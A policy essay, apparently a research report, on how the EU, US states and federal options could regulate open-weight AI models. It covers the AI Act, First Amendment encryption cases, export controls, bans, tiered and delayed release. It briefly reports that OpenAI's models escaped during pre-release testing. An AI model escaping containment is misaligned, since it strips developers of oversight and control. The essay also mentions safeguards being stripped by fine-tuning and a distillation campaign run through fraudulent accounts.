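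On August 24, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that builders of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents such builders in the EU, doesn't name the recipients.

The companies named publicly are OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that the AI Office questioned them about the summer's hacking incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the Commission asked for more information in November, including how many incidents there had been and where they affected the EU.

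These incidents involved closed models, and the law is uncertain even for those. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, which is when OpenAI's models escaped, according to a New York Times article cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The requests show that the AI Office will question large American companies, but they give little indication of what it would do if a builder in Beijing ignored it.

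The Commission has more influence over some absent builders than others. Meta earns a lot in Europe and could not easily ignore a fine. Alibaba sells cloud services there, and Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its industrial software. A smaller Chinese builder with few European customers has less to lose, and a European court would struggle to collect a fine from it.

The AI Office also has a small staff for this work, with 36 people in its evaluation unit when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. After the Hugging Face attack, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the Act through, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post. Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) reports his criticism and describes new channels for the public, whistleblowers and companies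 that use a model to alert the office.

A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028. Articles 51 and 53, which contain the 10²⁵ threshold and the relief for open models, are unchanged in the version of July 27.

From December 2, 2026, the amendment also bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or material depicting child sexual abuse. The ban lets regulators act against companies that sell such apps, and an open-source licence is no defence. But regulators will rarely notice someone who fine-tunes an image model on a home computer to make such images.

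### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December and due to take effect in January 2027, also leave builders free to publish weights and give open models no exemption. Both apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. An open-weight model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore be presumed to have systemic risk in the EU but fall outside both state laws. Most duties in the state laws apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. In California they must also describe how they secure "unreleased" weights, a duty that doesn't cover weights they have already published. SB 53 is milder than SB 1047, a California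 bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. De Gregorio criticised that bill for requiring "reasonable care" against critical risks, which he thought would favour closed models because builders of open ones can't see or control how people use them.

### Can the rules reach a published file?

De Gregorio argues that the Act's designers had closed models in mind, so many of the protections it relies on stop working once the weights are public. He wrote in May 2025 about a draft of the Code. The final version partly addresses this problem by ending the security duty when the weights are published and stressing safeguards before then. He prefers rules aimed at particular dangerous abilities, such as reliably writing attacks on critical software flaws, to rules for whole models.

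The best reply is that the most useful duties apply before publication. If a law makes a builder test what an attacker could do with its model, and reduce the risk while the weights are still private, it doesn't need to control the weights after release. The EU is also more consistent than the United States, which exempts open models from its voluntary reviews.

This reply depends on someone checking the builder's work. In November 2026 several civil society groups, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, pointed out in an open letter that the strictest duties depend on what builders declare about their own models. They asked the EU to develop its own ability to verify claims about computing and test results. A Chinese builder could understate its training compute by half, and the AI Office would have to estimate the true figure from the model's size and whatever the builder says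 about its data. The office can at least test an open-weight model without the builder's help, because anyone can download it. By then it's too late to stop the release, but a bad result could still justify designating the model and warning defenders.

### Do they discourage European openness?

The opposite complaint is that the Act makes openness too expensive for Europeans. A large American company can hire lawyers to prove that it has reduced systemic risks, while a European start-up may decide to keep its model closed or train a smaller one. European companies might then depend even more on foreign models, and many already like Chinese ones. Zhang writes that the American order against Fable 5 pushed them further toward Chinese models, since nobody can switch off a model that runs on a company's own computers. The Estonian firm Floxy reportedly cut its costs by about 92% when it moved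 to DeepSeek-V3.

The Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank where Özcan and colleagues work, finds other causes for Europe's weakness. According to its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, the EU has 5–6% of the world's AI computing power, compared with roughly 75% in the United States, and receives 6% of global funding for AI start-ups. Mistral's models are 6 to 12 months behind the leading American and Chinese ones. The think tank also warns that one serious misuse of an open model could lead to much harsher restrictions, so safety rules may protect openness in the long run.

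Computing and money probably explain more of the gap than the Act, since Europe was already behind when the duties began. The Act's burden also falls mainly on very large models, and Mistral signed the Code. But the rules may still do harm that goes unseen, because nobody can observe the models that European companies decided not to publish.

Meta's handling of Llama 3.2 is some evidence of the effect on foreign builders. In 2024 it withheld the image-reading versions from EU companies, blaming Europe's unpredictable regulation, though its main concern was data protection law. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a builder clearly excludes the EU in this way, a company that puts the model into a product for Europeans takes over the builder's duties. A small European firm could then be responsible for testing a model it didn't train.

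So far the threat of fines has not stopped the largest open releases. Meta published Muse Spark Open in October 2026 and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, both after enforcement had begun.

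## Proposals to license, restrict or fund open weights, and the legal limits

The EU places duties on builders of open models but does not forbid them to publish. A US ban on publishing would have to contend with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The closest precedent is the dispute over encryption software in the 1990s, when the United States tried to control a dual-use technology that anyone could copy over the internet.

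### The encryption cases

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects bank transfers and private letters, but it also hides the messages of criminals and foreign armies from intelligence agencies. In the early 1990s the United States kept strong encryption on the same export list as tanks and missiles. Anyone sending strong encryption software abroad needed a licence from the State Department.

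In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. People posted it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. In 1993 federal investigators began looking into whether Zimmermann had exported a weapon without a licence. Two years later MIT Press printed PGP's source code, the human-readable text of the program, as a book, because officials did not control printed books in the same way. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging Zimmermann, and a conviction could not have recalled the copies of PGP already released.

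Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked the State Department for permission to publish an encryption method he called Snuffle. The department refused, both for the source code and for the academic paper describing it. Bernstein sued and won, first in a district court and then before a panel of the Ninth Circuit, as Rozenshtein (2024) recounts in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. The panel reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It also objected to the licensing procedure, which let officials refuse on vague grounds without a firm deadline or review by a court. The full appeals court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but it never ruled. *Bernstein v. United States* therefore has no legal force, although other courts have often cited it.

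Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for his students. Officials told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but would need a licence for the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it said judges must also consider what the code does, and it sent the case back without striking down the export rules.

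By then the government had given up most of the controls. In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the arms list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. In January 2000 the department let anyone publish free encryption source code online, provided they sent the government a copy or the web address. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represented Bernstein, credits his case with changing the rules. Commercial pressure probably mattered at least as much, since no final judgment forced the change. Online shopping needed strong encryption, and American companies complained that they could usually export only weakened versions while foreign competitors sold strong ones.

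### Are weights like source code?

A file of weights resembles PGP in that anyone can copy it easily, it crosses borders as soon as someone posts it, and researchers learn from it. G.S. Hans, a law professor at Cornell, told the Commerce Department that AI companies might use the reasoning in *Bernstein* against export controls on weights, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Hears Arguments Favoring and Against Export Controls on AI Models* (2024). The digital rights group CDT (2024) also warned NTIA that the government might have to tailor any measures on open models to the First Amendment.

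Rozenshtein thinks the comparison between model weights and source code fails because people use them differently. A programmer can read source code and understand the idea behind it, but nobody can understand a model by reading its weights. Researchers can extract some meaning from weights, but only with elaborate computer analysis. Weights are mainly used to tell a computer what to do, and he compares them to object code, which courts have generally not treated as protected speech.

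Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. Limits on weights could violate the rights of people who use a model, just as a ban on selling a video game would violate the rights of players. Another exception is someone who publishes weights mainly to protest against AI regulation, though the government could still stop them if it had an important reason unrelated to suppressing speech and restricted no more speech than necessary. Rozenshtein thought few users needed the weights themselves, because in 2024 most people used closed models or ran models in the cloud. That argument is less convincing now, because a hospital that must keep records on its own machines needs the weights, as does every company that hosts Kimi or Llama for others.

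A July 2024 article on Lawfare argues the opposite, that language models have a claim to be "pure speech" because they model human expression. Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, which requires the government to show that a restriction is narrowly drawn and serves a compelling interest. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* disputes part of this argument, saying that ChatGPT may call Paul the best Beatle even if everyone at OpenAI disagrees, so its answer is hard to see as a message from one person to another. But it also accepts that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional.

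Rozenshtein has the better argument about the file itself, because a builder chooses the training data and methods but not the individual numbers. Even if courts decided that weights are speech, the government could regulate them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court treated a program that unlocked DVDs as speech but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did. A rule based on a model's ability to hack could survive for the same reason, but one that singled out models for the political opinions in their answers probably could not.

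A Chinese builder operating abroad has no First Amendment rights, but Americans might have a First Amendment right to receive its model. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive political publications from abroad. Thorlin (2026) concludes in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

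Model weights also differ greatly from encryption software in practice. A good programmer could rebuild encryption software from a published description, but rebuilding Kimi K3 from a paper would take enormous computing power. Nobody could avoid a control by printing the weights in a book either, because at 5,000 numbers a page Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would fill about 560 million pages. A control on unpublished weights could therefore last longer than the encryption controls did, at least until another builder publishes a similar model. Encryption is also mainly defensive, while a model that is good at hacking can be used to attack. The good results of freeing encryption are thus only weak evidence that publishing every model would be safe.

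### A licence with free-speech protections

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, although he considers it unclear whether weights are speech. Including them would make courts less likely to strike down the system, and it would protect builders from arbitrary decisions even if judges later ruled that weights are not speech.

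In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required censors to decide within a short, fixed time. A censor who wanted to stop a film had to go to court and prove that the law did not protect it, and the court had to rule promptly. The *Bernstein* panel found that the encryption licences lacked such protections.

Under similar rules for weights, an agency might have 30 days to test a model, and the builder could publish if the agency had not acted by then. To stop the release, the agency would have to show a judge evidence, for example, that the model could carry out attacks that no public model could. The judge could examine dangerous details in private. Officials could not refuse a licence because they disliked the model's politics or the builder's chief executive.

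The American government's recent dealings with builders of closed models fall well short of this. Its testing guidelines are secret and don't clearly define which models they cover, and its June letter to Anthropic gave no details of the danger.

But rules designed for films fit weights badly in one respect, because a court can still stop a cinema from showing a film after the first night, whereas an agency that misses its deadline cannot recall a dangerous model once its weights are released. Thirty days may also be too short for testing, since the 2025 trial of what novices could do in a biology laboratory gave them eight weeks. The law could allow more time for models that look dangerous in a quick first test, though longer deadlines would also give officials more opportunity to hold up releases they dislike.

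### Export controls before publication

In 2024, NTIA compared restricting, monitoring and promoting open weights, and the 2026 proposals develop these options. Khawam favours selective restriction, with export controls only at the right chokepoints.

Before weights are published, the government can restrict the sale of chips, the rental of chips in other countries and the transfer of the weights to foreign companies. Reason's *China has become an excuse to crack down on AI freedom* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commerce Department announced restrictions meant to stop Chinese models from being trained in data centres outside China. Such a rule takes effect before there are any weights to publish. It applies to companies that sell computing power, which are much easier to find than people who download a file, and it raises few free-speech problems.

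Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, replies that export controls buy time at best. He cites a study of American restrictions on exports to China from 2007, which found that the restrictions reduced the targeted imports in the short term but also led the affected Chinese firms to spend more on research and file more patents. Chip controls also do little about distillation. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Stout would rather AI companies guard their own services, since they can see suspicious accounts long before a regulator can.

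Companies should do that anyway, and it doesn't replace controls on chips. Extra time can also help, as it did when software makers repaired flaws before open models caught up with Claude Mythos. But chip controls slow all of a builder's work, including harmless models, and may speed up the development of Chinese chips that the United States can't control.

Export controls would be harder to use against an American builder that wants to publish. According to the *Harvard Law Review*, the exemption for widely available software reflects the First Amendment's protection of free access to information. If the Commerce Department ended the exemption and required a licence before publication, builders could challenge the rule with the arguments from *Bernstein*. A duty to notify the government, like the one that replaced the encryption licences, would be easier to defend in court. It would not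 stop a release, but a notice sent a month early with test results would help defenders prepare.

### A ban on open weights

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open weights would look like, whether a government could carry it out, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. The answers depend on whether the government bans companies from publishing or hosting weights, or bans everyone from downloading and running them.

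A ban on publishing weights would stop American builders, who have offices and money in the country, but not Moonshot. A ban on hosting would also affect Chinese models, and after Kimi K3 appeared, officials considered making American hosts liable for them. To enforce a ban on private use, the government would have to find out what people run on their own computers.

A ban on downloading would also face legal obstacles. Stout points out that the emergency law officials considered using exempts informational materials, and that courts relied on this exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 TikTok restrictions. He expects limits on services and transactions to have the best chance in court.

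The case for banning open weights is strongest for a model that could help one person kill a very large number of people. No known safeguard reliably survives fine-tuning, so the only sure protection is to keep the weights private. A ban in the United States alone, though, would remove American models and leave Chinese ones available, some of which have weaker safeguards. A joint ban by the United States and China on models above an agreed level of danger would achieve much more, but neither government has proposed one.

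A general ban would also disrupt a lot of ordinary work. Reason reports that open-weight models account for around 80% of traffic on OpenRouter. The share across all AI use is probably much lower, because OpenRouter attracts developers looking for cheap models, but thousands of products would still need to switch to a different model.

### Release in tiers

Anthropic has called for mandatory safety tests instead of a ban, but a testing requirement needs a rule for what happens after the test. Özcan and colleagues propose that builders publish weights only when there is credible evidence that the risks can be effectively reduced. Builders could still publish more capable models under the right conditions, but would withhold or restrict those that pose a credible threat.

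Open models vary so much that it makes sense to treat them differently from one another. Among the ten most downloaded text models in July 2025, some were about 400 times the size of others. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) reject a simple division of AI into open and closed. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes preserving the benefits of open weights in its lower tiers, while builders withhold the weights of frontier systems in Tier 3. It argues that other people can combine a published model with other models or build it into an agent, so testing the original cannot establish that the results will be safe.

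A tester might first fine-tune a model for hacking and biology, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If the altered model remained weak in these areas, the builder could release the weights at once. If it were somewhat dangerous, the builder might have to filter the training data and wait a few months. If it could cause a disaster, the builder would keep the weights and offer only a monitored service. Most open models, including the small ones that hospitals and researchers adapt, would face little or no delay.

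The tests may put a model in the wrong tier, however, and a model can become more dangerous after release as other people build better tools for it. If builders must demonstrate that a model is safe, their most convincing evidence is that it isn't very capable, since attackers can remove the known safeguards. The tiers could therefore amount to a ban on openly releasing frontier models.

Foreign releases also revive the rising-baseline problem. If the top tier began at the level of Claude Mythos 5, American models that good would stay closed even though anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro. But raising the limit after each foreign release would defeat its purpose. A fixed limit makes sense only if enough countries adopt it, and Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that one company can currently publish what another considers too dangerous.

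### An antitrust safe harbour

Other proposals aim to produce more American open models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, proposes giving the leading AI companies a safe harbour from antitrust law, which they want so that they can cooperate against security threats such as theft and distillation without penalties for collusion. In return, any company that used the safe harbour would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

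Gupta, Fuller and Speer argue that many developers use Chinese models because American releases are irregular, so nobody can plan around them. Regular releases would also let many hosts compete to offer the same American model, which would push its price down towards the cost of computing.

The trade is suited to cases where a state wants more release than a builder does. In the invented example from the start, the builder would lose 10 by publishing, while society as a whole would gain 20. A safe harbour worth 12 to the builder would give it a reason to publish without any payment from the government.

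The proposal would give companies a safe harbour for cooperating against theft only if they also publish weights. A company that considered publication too dangerous or costly would lose the safe harbour, even though the cooperation would be useful if nobody published any weights. Publishing a model would also give competitors some of what the companies want to protect from distillation. Evaluators would be under pressure to pass models, because customers and politicians would be waiting for each scheduled release. The risk evaluation would protect the public only if evaluators could fail a model without losing their funding or their next contract.

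### Public money for safer open models

In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) proposes that the government pay directly for open models through an advance market commitment. The government would promise a certain sum to American builders whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. It would pay only on delivery and take no shares in the companies. Hedlin thinks the programme would need tens of billions of dollars.

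He also proposes that agencies prefer secure American open models where they benefit from running and adapting their own models. This would build on the Energy Department's Genesis Open Models Initiative. Finally, he suggests that builders of closed models consider selling open-model builders the right to distil them. A closed builder would probably ask a high price, since it would be helping a competitor.

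The money would help builders of open models, some of whom say they struggle to attract investors because they give their weights away. Hedlin also argues that if the United States has no frontier open models, China may see any American proposal to limit them as an attempt to cripple Chinese industry. The two countries can accept the same limits if both have such models. The United States could also share its safety methods with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

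The plan depends on safeguards that people can't easily remove. Nobody has them yet, but Hedlin expects American researchers to develop them. If the government demanded such safeguards now, it might never pay out, but if it accepted weaker ones, it would be paying builders to spread dual-use abilities. The government could start with a smaller programme that rewarded models without hazardous biological knowledge, an area where filtering has had some success, and funded research on safeguards for other dual-use abilities.

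### Delayed release with early access for defenders

Another option is to give defenders the model before the builder publishes the weights. The government did something similar in June, when it let vetted users return to Mythos 5 a few days before it lifted the export controls. With open weights, the interval would have to be much longer, because the builder could not restrict the model again if defenders needed more time.

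In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a head start is enough only if defenders also have a better model than the attackers while they make repairs.

Suppose a builder withholds its weights for 90 days while vetted companies use the model to find software flaws. Software makers fix most of them by day 30, and a hospital installs the fixes by day 75, before the weights come out. But if a rival publishes an equally capable model on day 40, the hospital is exposed for 35 days. The first builder has also lost users to the rival and may not agree to a delay next time.

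The United States could require every American builder to delay release for the same period, but it can't require Moonshot to delay. Someone must also decide who counts as a defender. A small group would leave out most hospitals and foreign companies, while a large one would raise the chance that an attacker gets in or someone leaks the weights. Delay is less useful against biological threats, since developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes much longer than repairing software.

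Even so, a delay of a few months is one of the less burdensome limits. The builder can estimate in advance what it will lose, the public still gets the model, and testers have more time to find dangers that the builder missed.

### The objection from poorer countries

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, warns that limits on open models could make AI less safe if people have no supervised alternative. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, is mainly concerned about countries that lack computing power. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions (groups of data centres that rent out computing), and only 30 of those countries offer AI chips there. Elsewhere, organisations usually have to run a small model on ordinary servers or send their data to a foreign provider.

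If these organisations could no longer download good models, Gomes expects some to depend more on foreign cloud companies and others to use AI through informal channels or turn to providers outside Western rules, where nobody could check how they used it. He cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. These examples show that people evade bans, but neither measures what happens when a government restricts weights.

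Gomes's objection is strong against a general ban but much weaker against safety tests or a short delay. A limit on frontier models alone would leave the small models that ordinary servers can run. Few organisations in poor countries could run Kimi K3 themselves, so they would need a host even if its weights were public. Public weights would still let them switch hosts if one raised its prices or cut them off. Gomes also concedes that the same weights that make a country more independent let users remove safeguards, and the resulting attacks can hit poor countries too.

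Gomes proposes supervising the hardware instead of restricting the weights. Chips could prove what they were running (a technique called attestation) and limit large unverified jobs. An international body similar to the IAEA, the nuclear agency, would oversee the system. Weights could then circulate widely while inspectors watched for dangerous uses. But many existing chips lack these features, small models run on laptops, and a government could use the same system to monitor its critics. Gomes recognises the problems with older hardware and civil liberties, which mean his plan could not replace the other options soon.

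### The options compared

| Option | Whom it binds | When it acts | Copies already public | Foreign builders | Aims it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls before publication | Sellers of chips and computing power, and holders of unpublished weights | Before training or transfer | No effect | Slows those that need American chips | The state keeps a lead and gains time; American builders face weaker foreign competition but lose some customers |
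| Ban | American builders and hosts, and possibly users | At publication, hosting or download | Hosts may remove them, but private copies remain | Limits their American business only | The state reduces easy access; builders of closed models lose competitors |
| Release in tiers | Builders in countries that adopt it | Before each release | No effect | None, unless their governments join or the rule covers sales to the country | The state stops the most dangerous releases; builders can still publish weaker models |
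| Antitrust safe harbour | Companies that accept the trade | At scheduled releases, after a risk evaluation | No effect, but offers alternatives | More American competition and joint action against distillation | The state gets more American open models; builders may cooperate on security |
| Public funding | Builders that want the money | On delivery of a model that meets the standards | No effect, but safer models may replace some | More American competition, and safety methods they could copy | The state gains influence and safer models; builders get paid for models they give away |
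| Delay with early access | American builders and the defenders they admit | Between testing and publication | No effect | None, and their releases can end the head start | The state gains time for repairs; builders can still publish |
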